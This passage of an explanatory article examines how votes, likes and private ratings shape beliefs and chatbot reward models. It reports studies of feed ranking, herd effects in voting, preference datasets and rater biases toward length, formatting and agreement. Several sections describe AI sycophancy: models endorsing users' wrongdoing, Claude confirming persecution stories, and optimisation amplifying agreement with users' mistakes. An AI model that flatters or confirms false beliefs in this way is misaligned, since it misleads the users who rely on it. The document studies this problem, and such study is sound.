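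For the three forecasts, the researchers measured error as the squared difference between a belief and the outcome, which was scored 100 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose two readers put the chance of a record July at 40 and 80, and July sets the record. Their individual errors are 3,600 and 400, an average of 2,000. Their average belief is 60, which gives a collective error of 1,600. If both readers move to 60, the average individual error falls to 1,600 but the collective error stays the same. Measuring both shows whether the group's average belief became more accurate or its members only moved closer to each other's beliefs.

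To compare two feeds, Burton and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 100 readers from each and counted how often one feed's group improved more than the other's. A result of 50% would mean no difference. The table shows how often the "intelligence-based" feed, which the researchers had designed to improve accuracy, beat each of the others:

| Feed | Posts shown | Intelligence-based feed better on collective accuracy | Intelligence-based feed better on individual accuracy |
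|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any three | 67% | 80% |
| Plain engagement | Most votes of any kind, up or down | 17% | 25% |
| Personalised engagement | Most upvotes from the reader's own political side | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging-based | Most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | Most upvotes from the other side plus passes from the reader's own side | n/a | n/a |

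On average, the personalised engagement feed led readers to less accurate beliefs and less consensus than any of the other four feeds. The bridging-based feed, which favoured posts that both sides approved of, was meant to increase agreement on the three matters of opinion. It did better than the personalised feed in 65% of comparisons, but worse than the random feed, the plain engagement feed and the intelligence-based feed.

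The personalised engagement feed misled its readers, but they rated its posts as more insightful than readers of any other feed rated theirs, and gave them more upvotes and fewer downvotes. Readers of the plain engagement feed found their posts the least civil and the most emotional, yet that feed beat the intelligence-based one on accuracy by a wide margin. Burton's summary in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* says that the intelligence-based rule improved factual judgements compared with engagement-based ranking. That is true only of the comparison with personalised engagement ranking.

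The personalised rule counted only upvotes from the reader's own side, so it ranked posts by the approval of like-minded people rather than by engagement in general. The plain rule counted objections as well as approval, so it could show readers posts that their own side disliked. In this experiment, the misleading signal was approval from one's own side, which is closer to a chatbot's thumbs-up than to a count of every click.

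The result is suggestive, but it rests on only three forecasts, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* reports that the effects varied considerably by topic. Each feed had only about 200 readers, so the groups of 100 overlapped heavily, and the percentages in the table don't show how reliably the result would recur with new people. The posts were arguments about uncertain events, and the researchers did not select them for being false. They showed that ranking can make people's forecasts worse, which can happen without misinformation.

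Researchers have found much less on real platforms. According to Iyer, the chronological feed in the Facebook and Instagram experiment made no statistically significant difference to what people knew about the election or the news. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) cites large experiments on political hostility in which changing the feed reduced polarisation, increased it or had no detectable effect.

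The two kinds of experiment put people in different situations. Burton and colleagues gave readers three posts on a topic and asked about it again immediately afterwards. Links to political news made up only 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook during the 2020 campaign, and users could also hear about the election from friends, television and other websites. The Facebook researchers suggested that three months might be too short to change people's views, and noted that users with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds the algorithm had ranked.

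*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* describes an experiment that cut people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% over several months. The researchers found no measurable effect on the outcomes they had chosen in advance, even among those who had previously seen the most from these sources. That group matters because the average user saw little from untrustworthy sources and a small minority saw most of it, so misinformation might affect only the people who see a lot of it.

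## Whether one person's vote sways the next

When a feed ranks posts by votes, those near the top get more attention and therefore more votes, which keeps them there. An early lead can grow this way whether or not the post deserved it, especially where vote counts are visible. This process does not in itself favour false posts over true ones.

Chatbots learn mostly from private ratings, which don't sway later raters. But a mistake that most raters make independently still ends up in the training data.

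### From rank to votes and back

Reddit's r/popular page shows everyone the same list of popular posts, which makes the loop easier to observe than in a personalised feed. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, recorded the top 100 posts every two minutes for 11 months and analysed a sample of 10,000. If a post had received twice as many votes as another in the previous ten minutes, its odds of being in the top 50 two minutes later were 161% higher. Posts near the top also drew comments faster, and the rate fell sharply below rank 80. The researchers ran no experiment, so they couldn't rule out that the top posts were simply more interesting.

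In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) showed 204 Americans lists of ten news articles about the same event. They shuffled the order for each reader and assigned like and share counts at random, so neither depended on an article's merits. Readers picked one article from each of four lists. The top article received 17.8% of clicks and the bottom one 7.8%. The article with the most likes received 21%, and the one with the fewest 7.2%. The counts alone predicted clicks better than either an article's position or its fit with the reader's politics.

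### Early votes and later ones

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the best-known experiment on visible popularity. Its 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided the second group into eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero.

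The choices of participants who saw no counts measured how appealing each song was without social influence. In all eight worlds with visible counts, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among those participants. Different songs also became hits in different worlds, although the worlds had the same songs and similar listeners. Both effects grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

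A song's download count therefore reflected both its appeal and who happened to arrive early. A real platform has only one world, so nobody can compare a post's success across eight of them to see how much was luck.

Salganik and Watts (2008) went further in *Leading the Herd Astray* by inverting the songs' true popularity, so that the least popular appeared to be the most popular. The resulting market had 12,207 participants, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

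*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment with votes on a live news-aggregation site similar to Reddit. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. The researchers randomly chose some comments to receive an up-vote and others to receive a down-vote, and left the rest alone, so the extra vote carried no information about a comment's quality.

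The *Science* paper on social influence bias (Taylor, 2013) found that the up-vote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised comments' final scores by 25%. The down-vote had no lasting effect on average, because some users added their own down-votes while others corrected it with up-votes. Users did not correct undeserved up-votes in the same way. The researchers found little sign that the up-vote had attracted more positive people to vote, and concluded that some users had changed their opinion of the comment.

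This is strong evidence that earlier votes influence later ones, but it doesn't show that the influence helps false comments, because the researchers did not record whether the comments were true. An undeserved up-vote would presumably help an accurate comment as much as a false one.

Visible ratings can make people better informed. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) set up an online market in which people chose between two paid quizzes and a safe payment. Those who took a quiz could rate it from one to five stars, and later participants saw the average and the number of ratings. When one quiz was easier for everyone, the ratings helped people find it, and earnings rose. In another version, one quiz suited people under 30 and the other people over 50. Ratings then left average earnings unchanged but shifted money toward the age group whose quiz was rated well.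 Which quiz that was depended partly on who arrived first.

A factual question is more like the market with one easier quiz, because the right answer is the same for everyone. This suggests that visible votes should help people find the truth, but the voters in the two cases have different evidence. The quiz takers rated a quiz they had just taken, and those who earned more gave higher ratings. Someone who up-votes a claim about vaccines has usually had no such test of whether it is right.

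### A model of the loop

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, turned the loop into a mathematical model and then tried it on people. In the model, readers arrive one at a time, see a ranked list of N articles and click on one. The chance of clicking on a given article is proportional to

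β^(N − r) × C

Here r is the article's position, with 1 at the top, and C is the reader's preference for articles of that political stance. The number β measures position bias. If β is 1.1, readers are 10% more likely to click on an article than on an equally appealing one just below it.

After clicking, the reader may "highlight" the article, meaning like or share it. The platform keeps separate popularity scores for left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers. Each click changes an article's score as follows:

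| Reader's action | Added to the score for the reader's own group | Added to the scores for the other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Click only | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Click and highlight | 1 + η | (1 − λ)(1 + η) |

The platform chooses η, the extra reward for active engagement, and λ, the degree of personalisation. At λ = 0 everyone sees the same ranking, while at λ = 1 each group's ranking is unaffected by the other groups. The next reader sees the articles in order of their new scores.

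D'Ignazi and colleagues showed 432 Americans randomly ordered lists of articles to find realistic values for readers' behaviour. They estimated β at 1.09, which means readers are about 2.2 times as likely to click the top article in a list of ten as an equally appealing one at the bottom. Readers favoured articles that matched their own politics. Those with extreme views highlighted about half of the articles they opened, while everyone else highlighted 30–40%.

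That difference matters only if the platform rewards highlights. At η = 0, a click counts the same whoever makes it. At η = 100, a reader who highlights half the time adds an average of 1 + 100 × 0.5 = 51 points per click, while one who highlights 35% of the time adds 36. The more extreme reader therefore has about 40% more influence on what the next person sees.

D'Ignazi and colleagues then recruited 1,534 people for an experiment in which every click updated the ranking. They compared a plain ranking (λ = 0, η = 0) with a personalised one that strongly rewarded highlights (λ = 1, η = 100). Under the personalised ranking, left-leaning and right-leaning readers clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, mostly in place of centrist news. The average position of extreme-right articles rose from 7.7 in the plain ranking to 3.2 in the personalised ranking that right-leaning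 readers saw.

Participants saw no vote counts in this experiment, so earlier readers could influence them only through the order of the list. Hiding the counts on a platform would therefore leave part of the loop in place. The experiment changed λ and η together, so it can't show which mattered more. In simulations, each raised both extremism and polarisation, and personalisation had the larger effect on polarisation. Each topic and ranking also had only three separate runs, too few for a reliable test that treats each run as one observation.

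D'Ignazi and colleagues define extremism as how far the clicked articles lie from the political centre, and polarisation as the gap between what left-leaning and right-leaning readers click on. They took each article's stance from a website that grades news outlets from left to right. Neither measure captures falsehood, because an article from an outlet anywhere on that scale can be accurate or wrong.

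In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) do connect the loop to misinformation, using a closely related model. They represent the truth, such as the actual net benefit of a vaccine, as a point on a line. Each article reports a value on that line, and the further the value is from the truth, the more misleading the article is. Readers have their own estimates, and readers with more extreme estimates are more likely to highlight an article that agrees with them.

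Suppose 10% of readers highlight an article that reports the true value, while 30% highlight one that is two units off. With η = 0, either article gets one point per click. With η = 10, the accurate article gets an average of 2 points per click and the misleading one gets 4. The misleading article rises in the ranking, more people click on it, and the articles people click on are, on average, further from the truth. Germano and colleagues call this "crowding out the truth". In their model, personalisation increases polarisation but has no effect on misinformation.

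The result depends on where the truth lies relative to the two sides. The main version of the model places the truth close to the point that divides them, so readers with extreme views are also badly mistaken. This assumption may be reasonable for the size of a policy's effect, where both sides exaggerate. It fits poorly for the question of whether vaccines cause autism, because the correct answer is no and a compromise between the two camps would be wrong.

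Germano and colleagues also looked for the loop's effects in surveys from Italy and the United States. They compared people who relied on the internet or Facebook for political information with people who did not, before and after Facebook gave more weight to active reactions in 2018. The first group became more hostile to the other side and more likely to report extreme positions. These outcomes again measure polarisation, so the model's prediction about misinformation remains untested.

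### What private ratings leave behind

When raters can't see each other's choices, a lucky first vote can't attract more votes, and a high ranking doesn't bring an answer more raters. Much of the trouble in the music market therefore doesn't arise in ordinary preference data.

Private voting helps only if raters are more often right than wrong, however. Suppose 101 people choose between a true answer and a false one. They either vote privately, and the majority wins, or they vote in public and everyone copies the first person. Copying is an extreme assumption, but it makes the difference easy to see:

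| Chance that a person judging alone picks the false answer | Chance that the false answer wins a private vote | Chance that it wins if everyone copies the first voter |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 40% |
| 60% | 98% | 60% |

If each person has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of private votes is almost always right, while a vote in which everyone copies the first voter is right only 60% of the time. If each person instead has a 60% chance of preferring the false answer, the private majority is almost always wrong. Copying then does better, because the first voter still has a 40% chance of being right.

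Collecting more ratings doesn't correct an error that most raters share. If 60% of raters prefer the false answer, the Bradley–Terry formula scores it about 0.4 points above the true one, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. A thousand more raters of the same kind only make that estimate more precise. Random slips are less harmful. If every rater knows the right answer but 20% press the wrong button, the true answer still leads by about 1.4 points.

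### Forum votes and likes as training labels

Some developers have trained models on public votes, which brings the popularity loop into the training data. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues built the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (2023) for training reward models. It contains 385,000 comparisons between Reddit comments on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Each example contains a question, two replies, and a label for the reply with the higher score, which is up-votes minus down-votes.

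Older comments tend to score higher because more people have seen them. The dataset therefore includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. If a reply from the morning has 20 points and one from the afternoon has 25, the afternoon reply counts as better. If the morning reply has the higher score, it may have scored higher only because more people saw it, so the pair is excluded.

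This rule accounts for the advantage of being early, but not for the influence of earlier votes on later ones. Suppose the morning reply ends with 25 points and the afternoon one would have ended with 22. If a chance up-vote raises the afternoon reply's score by 25%, the average effect that Muchnik and colleagues found on their site, it ends with 27.5. The dataset then records it as the better answer, though it would have left the pair out without the extra vote. The creators suggest that developers may get better results by training only on pairs with a large gap, such as those where one comment has twice the other's score. That would also remove many of the pairs included because of a chance vote.

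The Stanford researchers warn that users who voted independently might have made different choices, and that a reward model trained on the dataset may not work well where people vote without seeing a score. They also say that the preferred reply is "not necessarily the more factual one", since most comments cite no sources, except in the AskHistorians forum, where moderators expect citations.

Developers of early reward models, often called preference models, also used votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, the successor to the Reddit dataset, includes both sources. The catalogue *awesome llm human preference datasets* lists another collection, from the AI company Hugging Face, that covers 10 million Stack Exchange questions with at least two answers each. Votes on programming answers may be more reliable than most, because a voter can run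 the code before approving it and, like the quiz takers, see a result. Voters can seldom test an answer about history or law this way.

Likes on social media are further from a judgement of accuracy. In *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025) collected 2.7 million comments on Brazilian videos about climate change. To produce models that write popular comments, they trained versions of Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, on the most-liked 10% of comments in a category. For comparison, they trained other versions on randomly chosen comments.

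The researchers estimated how many likes each model-written comment would get by looking up the like count of the most similar real comment. They did not post the models' comments. A model trained on well-liked emotional comments would earn an estimated 7.25 likes per comment, compared with 2.20 for one trained on random emotional comments. These estimates are unstable. The first figure fell to 4.88 when the researchers averaged the like counts of the two most similar comments.

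Dong and colleagues also trained models to write comments that accepted climate change, denied it, or denied it in extreme terms. The predicted number of likes was 3.23 for acceptance, 1.91 for denial and 2.37 for extreme denial. Acceptance still ranked highest when they averaged over up to five similar comments. They warn that extreme denial could be highly engaging. It was predicted to get more likes than ordinary denial, but a developer seeking likes on this subject would have done better with comments that accepted climate change.

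That is limited evidence against the idea that training on popularity must favour falsehood. The researchers chose each model's position on climate change in advance, rather than training a model on popular comments of every kind and seeing which side it took. Brazilian YouTube users may also accept climate science more readily than some other audiences.

### The slower loop between one model and the next

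Even private ratings can create a feedback loop if a developer keeps retraining a chatbot on them. Each version then affects the ratings used to train the next, although no user has seen another's vote.

One reason is that people can rate only the answers they receive. If a chatbot almost never admits that it doesn't know something, its users can rarely reward it for doing so, and the next reward model learns little about such answers. People may also get used to a chatbot's style, or pick up its mistakes and then approve of answers that repeat them.

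The chatbot also influences who stays to rate it. Suppose 20 of 100 users enjoy flattery and 80 dislike it. With each new version, 1% of the first group and 10% of the second leave. After five versions, about 19 of the first group and 47 of the second remain, so the share who enjoy flattery has grown from 20% to 29%. No user's tastes have changed, but a developer who looked only at the ratings would think they had.

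Bohren and colleagues observed a related problem in their quiz market. They replaced the star ratings with a simple recommender that predicted each person's earnings from age, gender, confidence and attitude to risk. Its training data on each quiz came only from people who had chosen to take it. The recommender raised average earnings, but people who took the right quiz on its advice earned less than those who took the right quiz after seeing ratings from their own age group. Bohren and colleagues suggest that the self-selected training data may be the cause. They trained the recommender only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the error would grow with each round.

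A developer could avoid these effects by reusing ratings from before the chatbot's release, but people's preferences change with time and context, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out. A label collected once may therefore be a poor guide when a developer trains on it repeatedly. New ratings reflect what users want now, including preferences shaped by the current chatbot.

This loop runs much more slowly than a feed's. In the r/popular sample, a post held its position for an average of seven and a half minutes, whereas a chatbot developer has to train and release a new model before the next cycle can begin. Meta's fifteen successive versions of one chatbot, examined in a later section, offer a rare chance to observe several cycles. The delay gives developers time to compare each version with the last and withhold any that has become less accurate. They can do this only if they test accuracy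 separately, because users will still give good ratings to a model that has learned their mistakes.

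## Whether people approve of false or misleading answers

Most people prefer the more accurate of two answers when they can see the difference. In the closest tests, they chose it about three-quarters of the time. However, they also favor answers that agree with them or look authoritative, and may prefer a false answer for either reason.

A rating will favour the truth only if the rater cares which answer is true and can tell. Some raters can tell at once, because they know the subject or can look it up. Others find out only when they act on the answer, and their rating can reflect what they learned only if they give it afterwards.

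### How often raters pick the wrong answer

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring directly whether people approve of false answers in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* They had a language model write two long factual answers to each prompt, then planted errors in one of them. Three non-experts judged the pairs. They called 18% of them ties and chose the more accurate answer in 76.83% of the rest. Across all judgements, including ties, they chose the more accurate answer about 63% of the time and the faulty one about 19%.

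Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 77% preference puts the accurate answer about 1.2 points ahead, so a reward model trained on these raters would learn to favour accuracy. The conditions suited the accurate answers, though, because the same model wrote both texts and neither had a systematic advantage in style. Many of the errors were easy to miss. An AI judge asked to pick the better text chose the accurate one 63% of the time, and 81% when it could check claims by searching the web.

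*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar rate for raters who could see the source material behind the answers. They made 96 comparisons and called 39 ties. Their choice matched an automatic correctness score in 41 of the other 57, or 72%. Because there were so few choices, the true rate could plausibly be between 59% and 82%.

People seem to do worse when they have to rate accuracy numerically. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Correct answers averaged 3.77 for perceived accuracy and incorrect ones 3.62, a gap of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Participants also saw labels showing how confident the system was, which may have narrowed the gap. Still, the result is a reason for caution about thumbs-up data, because a user who presses that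 button usually has no second answer for comparison.

Surge AI, which sells expert ratings, gives a much worse account of the volunteers who vote on LMArena. Its staff disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes they examined. In one case, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so simple arithmetic was enough to catch the mistake. But Surge doesn't explain how it chose or judged the votes, and disagreeing with a vote is not the same as finding a factual error.

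Other checks on arena votes are less discouraging. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 100 votes on chatbots that search the web with the choices of three experts. The experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. The researchers warn that many prompts have no single correct answer and that only the user knows what the prompt was for.

Some bad votes are probably accidental. MIT News describes an analysis in which removing two of more than 57,000 votes changed which model came first on a leaderboard. In some of the influential votes, the user had picked the answer that seemed clearly worse. Systematic errors matter more, and several features of an answer can cause them.

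### Length, formatting and confidence

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, used about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, to estimate how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning. They controlled for the other features and for which model wrote the answer. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11.0% higher odds of winning. The increase was 8.3% for length and 16.8% for variety of vocabulary. These effects are modest. If two answers would otherwise split the vote evenly, an 11% rise in the odds gives the one with more bold text 52.6% of the vote.

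The link with bold text was stronger on some subjects. In a simpler analysis that looked only at formatting, the odds of winning rose by 63.7% on politics, 36.0% on health and 15.0% on education. The increase on politics would turn an even contest into 62% against 38%. This might mean voters rely on appearance where they can't easily check the facts, but the estimates for single subjects are too uncertain to rank with confidence.

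Voters' preference for bold text would be harmless if better answers also used more of it. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by comparing the arena's ranking of models with the models' scores on tests of ability. The ranking's correlation with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was 0.75. If voters' preference for formatting were pure bias, adjusting the ranking for formatting should have raised the correlation. It fell slightly, to 0.74, a change well within the margin of error.

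Models that people vote for in the arena tend to answer hard questions correctly. The correlation of 0.75 is good evidence that the votes reward more than how impressive an answer looks. But reward models learn from individual votes, and a strong model can still lose an individual vote to a worse answer.

Length causes a similar difficulty. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), an AI judge told to prefer longer answers reproduced 57.1% of people's choices in one set of arena votes, where guessing would get 50%. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared pieces of legal work of different quality. The researchers then regenerated the weaker pieces to reverse which of the two was longer, and annotators judged 300 of the new pairs. The researchers estimated that about 66% of the preference for better work, beyond chance, depended on its length. If annotators had picked the better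 piece 80% of the time, for example, about 20 of the 30 points above chance would depend on length. Thorough legal work often needs more words, so length is a useful clue to quality except when weak answers are also long.

Language models often sound sure when they are wrong, so their confidence is a poor clue to accuracy. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedges were still somewhat informative, since 64.0% of hedged answers to the same test questions were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones.

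People judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are, according to work by Hosking and colleagues (2024) cited in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026). Hedges can make people less likely to accept wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI partner's wrong contributions when these carried no hedge, and 34% when researchers who knew the right answers hedged exactly those contributions. Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty missed some errors and flagged some correct contributions, and they made no statistically significant difference.

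A well-placed hedge helps the user, but it also makes the answer look less correct. If raters mark the answer down for that, a model can gain approval by dropping its hedges without making fewer mistakes.

### Citations, expertise and instructions

Voters seem to favor answers with citations even when the citations are irrelevant. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each cited web page supported the claim attached to it. In a Bradley–Terry analysis, citations that supported the claim were associated with winning votes, with a coefficient of 0.285. The coefficient for irrelevant citations was almost as high, at 0.273, which suggests that many voters don't use the citations to check the answer.

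Researchers voting on answers about scientific literature behaved differently. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed papers and an hour's training. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155 and irrelevant or contradictory ones −0.154, so a bad citation hurt an answer about as much as a good one helped it. Length also mattered less than in Search Arena. When the platform's creators reviewed 133 votes from the wider research community, they judged 12 (9%) to be wrong.

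*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons. With other features held constant, the researchers who compared the answers preferred those that drew on a wider range of sources but contained fewer citations in total. Length had no significant effect. In a second dataset of 169 comparisons, raters who had PhDs or were studying for them penalised answers whose citations did not match their reference lists.

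Expertise may not fully explain the difference between SciArena's votes and Search Arena's. SciArena also removed bold text and bullet points and gave both models the same retrieved papers, so its voters had fewer distractions. A scientific setting doesn't guarantee careful votes, either. On another platform for research questions, *OmniScientist* (2025) found that answers with more citations consistently scored higher, even when they discussed the sources only briefly.

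*Whose Gold?* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by having crowdworkers and screened experts judge the same 10,461 pairs of answers, with two judgments per pair from each group. The groups disagreed substantially on individual pairs, so choosing experts changes what a reward model learns. Showing that the change is always toward accuracy would take a separate check of the facts.

Experts can also be more consistent. In SciArena, researchers made the same choice 94% of the time when asked again after at least two weeks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants who judged how well chatbots used personal memories repeated their choices only 68% of the time after three days. Some of that difference must come from the questions, since a person's taste in personalised replies can reasonably change.

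Developers can instruct raters to put correctness first. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a strict version in which raters with science or engineering degrees saw a reference answer beside each pair of answers and could consider length, fluency and formatting only to break ties. This removes most of the need to guess which answer is correct. But the researchers did not compare it with looser instructions, so it is unclear how much the instructions would achieve without the reference answer.

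### Agreement with the user

Some raters find the correct verdict but choose not to give it. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) examined the political statements that crowdworkers had most often misjudged. In most of these cases, the workers had found the correct verdict on a fact-checking website, then changed their answer to fit their own opinion.

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that whether a chatbot's answer matched the user's views helped predict which answer raters would prefer. The study used older models, but it established that an answer could earn reward for agreeing with the user, separately from its accuracy.

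*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

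Across all the prompts, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% figure appears to be an average gap in percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was 0% by construction and a relative increase over zero is undefined.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people to see how users responded. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a reply that supported them or one that said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives in an eight-round chat with a flattering or an unflattering model.

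People rated the flattering answers 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. In the live chats, those who talked to the flattering model felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Participants often described the flattering models as objective or fair.

These ratings reflect sycophancy, meaning support for the user's conduct, rather than friendliness. In one experiment that varied both the content and the tone of the reply, a warm, human-like style did not significantly change the quality ratings or how right people felt they were.

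The experiments by Cheng and colleagues don't directly concern misinformation, because affirming an action differs from asserting a falsehood. If a user has skipped a friend's wedding and a chatbot replies, "You did what was right for you," the advice may be poor, but no fact-checker could mark the sentence false. Cheng and colleagues say that this kind of affirmation is hard to check against any outside truth. Their experiments show that people reward being told they behaved well, but not whether they equally reward being told that vaccines cause autism if they already believe it.

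Reward models learn people's preference for agreement. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people and reward models favored agreeable answers to a similar degree. The reward models differed much more from people's choices when an answer was vague or full of jargon, so some faults in reward models don't come from their raters.

### Rating an answer before the results are in

Users usually rate advice before it has had time to fail, as Williams and colleagues warned. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at ratings of conversations that might lead users astray, and at ratings where the users seemed to have already acted.

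The researchers first used AI classifiers to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for three risks: that a conversation might distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. Anthropic, which employs some of the researchers, estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for replaced value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions against the user's values.

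The risk to beliefs is the closest to misinformation. In these conversations, Claude most often confirmed something the user already suspected, such as a plot by colleagues or a partner's hidden feelings, and seldom invented a falsehood. In the severe cases, it replied to elaborate stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED", and many users built further claims on each confirmation.

The researchers examined ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average where users seemed to have already acted against their values or adopted moral judgements that weren't their own. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it.

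This reversal did not extend to false beliefs. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, still rated their conversations more favourably than average. Most kept the belief, although some had ended relationships or lost money. People soon see the reply to a bad message, but if they wrongly believe that colleagues are spying on them, they may take each later event as further proof. Delaying ratings until after the outcome therefore won't correct them unless users also realise that they were wrong.

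Even the reversal for actions and value judgements is weaker evidence than it looks. The classifiers often recognised these cases by expressions of regret, and people who say they regret a conversation are naturally less likely to give it a thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations, rated by people who had chosen to give feedback, rather than asking the same users to rate the same advice before and after acting on it. A thumbs-up also applied to a whole conversation, so we can't tell from it whether the user would have preferred a more truthful reply where the conversation went wrong.

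Even so, this is evidence from a real product that users can approve of a chatbot after it has helped mislead them. Readers in Burton and colleagues' experiment also thought most highly of the feed that misled them. Such approval helps explain why OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, which a later section examines, could do well with users at first.

### Which questions are most at risk

Everyday questions differ a good deal in whether a rater can tell that an answer is false or misleading, cares that it is, and finds out before rating it. The last column below gives the likely result for each question, inferred from the evidence above rather than from a direct test of these questions.

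| The user asks | Can the user tell at once? | Does the user want the truth? | Does the outcome come before the rating? | What the rating probably rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why does my program crash? | Yes, by running the corrected code | Yes | Usually | The correct answer |
| Will a round pan do for this cake? | Yes, with some arithmetic | Yes | Seldom | The correct answer, if the user checks |
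| Is this mole harmless? | Rarely | Yes, but the user hopes for good news | Rarely | Confidence and reassurance |
| Did a politician I dislike take bribes? | Only by looking it up | Often less than a satisfying answer | Almost never | Agreement |
| Was I right to shout at my brother? | There may be no agreed answer | The user often wants support more | Sometimes | Support for the user |

Misinformation is most likely with questions like those about the mole and the politician. Both have a true answer, but the user can't easily tell what it is and may prefer another. The main risk with the question about the brother is sycophancy.

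A paid rater comparing two answers about a stranger's mole, unlike the patient, has little reason to hope for good news, and may have time to consult a medical website. But the rater will never learn what the doctor said, and may care less than the patient about getting it right. Replacing users with paid raters should therefore reduce the reward for agreeing with the user more reliably than it reduces the reward for a confident, well-presented mistake.

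The effect on a whole chatbot depends on how common each kind of question is. About 40% of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied involved software development, and less than 1% of those carried a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle did, but these were much less common. In Search Arena, simple factual lookups made up only 19.3% of prompts, and voters' preference for longer answers was less than half as strong on those as on prompts overall. A developer could therefore collect ratings that favour the truth on average and still train a reward model that favours falsehood on some of the questions where users are least able to notice it.

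## How optimisation enlarges or shrinks a bias in the ratings

Shapira and colleagues prove, for an idealised version of training, that whether training on ratings makes a model more or less sycophantic depends mainly on which answers earn more reward. The size of the change depends on the optimisation pressure and on how often the model agreed to begin with. When they tested public reward models on prompts built to contain a user's mistake, agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

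### A worked example

In the idealised case, training reweights each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the optimisation pressure. Suppose a user believes that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. The model either agrees, which it does 30% of the time, or corrects the user.

If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, its Bradley–Terry reward is about 0.41 points higher, and each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the probability of agreement starts at 30%, the odds rise from 30/70 ≈ 0.43 to 0.43 × 1.5⁴ ≈ 2.17 at β = 4, a probability of 68%. If only 40% of raters prefer agreement, each unit of β multiplies the odds by two-thirds.

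| Optimisation pressure | Agreement if 60% of raters prefer it | If 50% prefer it | If 40% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| β = 1 | 39% | 30% | 22% |
| β = 4 | 68% | 30% | 8% |
| β = 10 | 96% | 30% | 0.7% |

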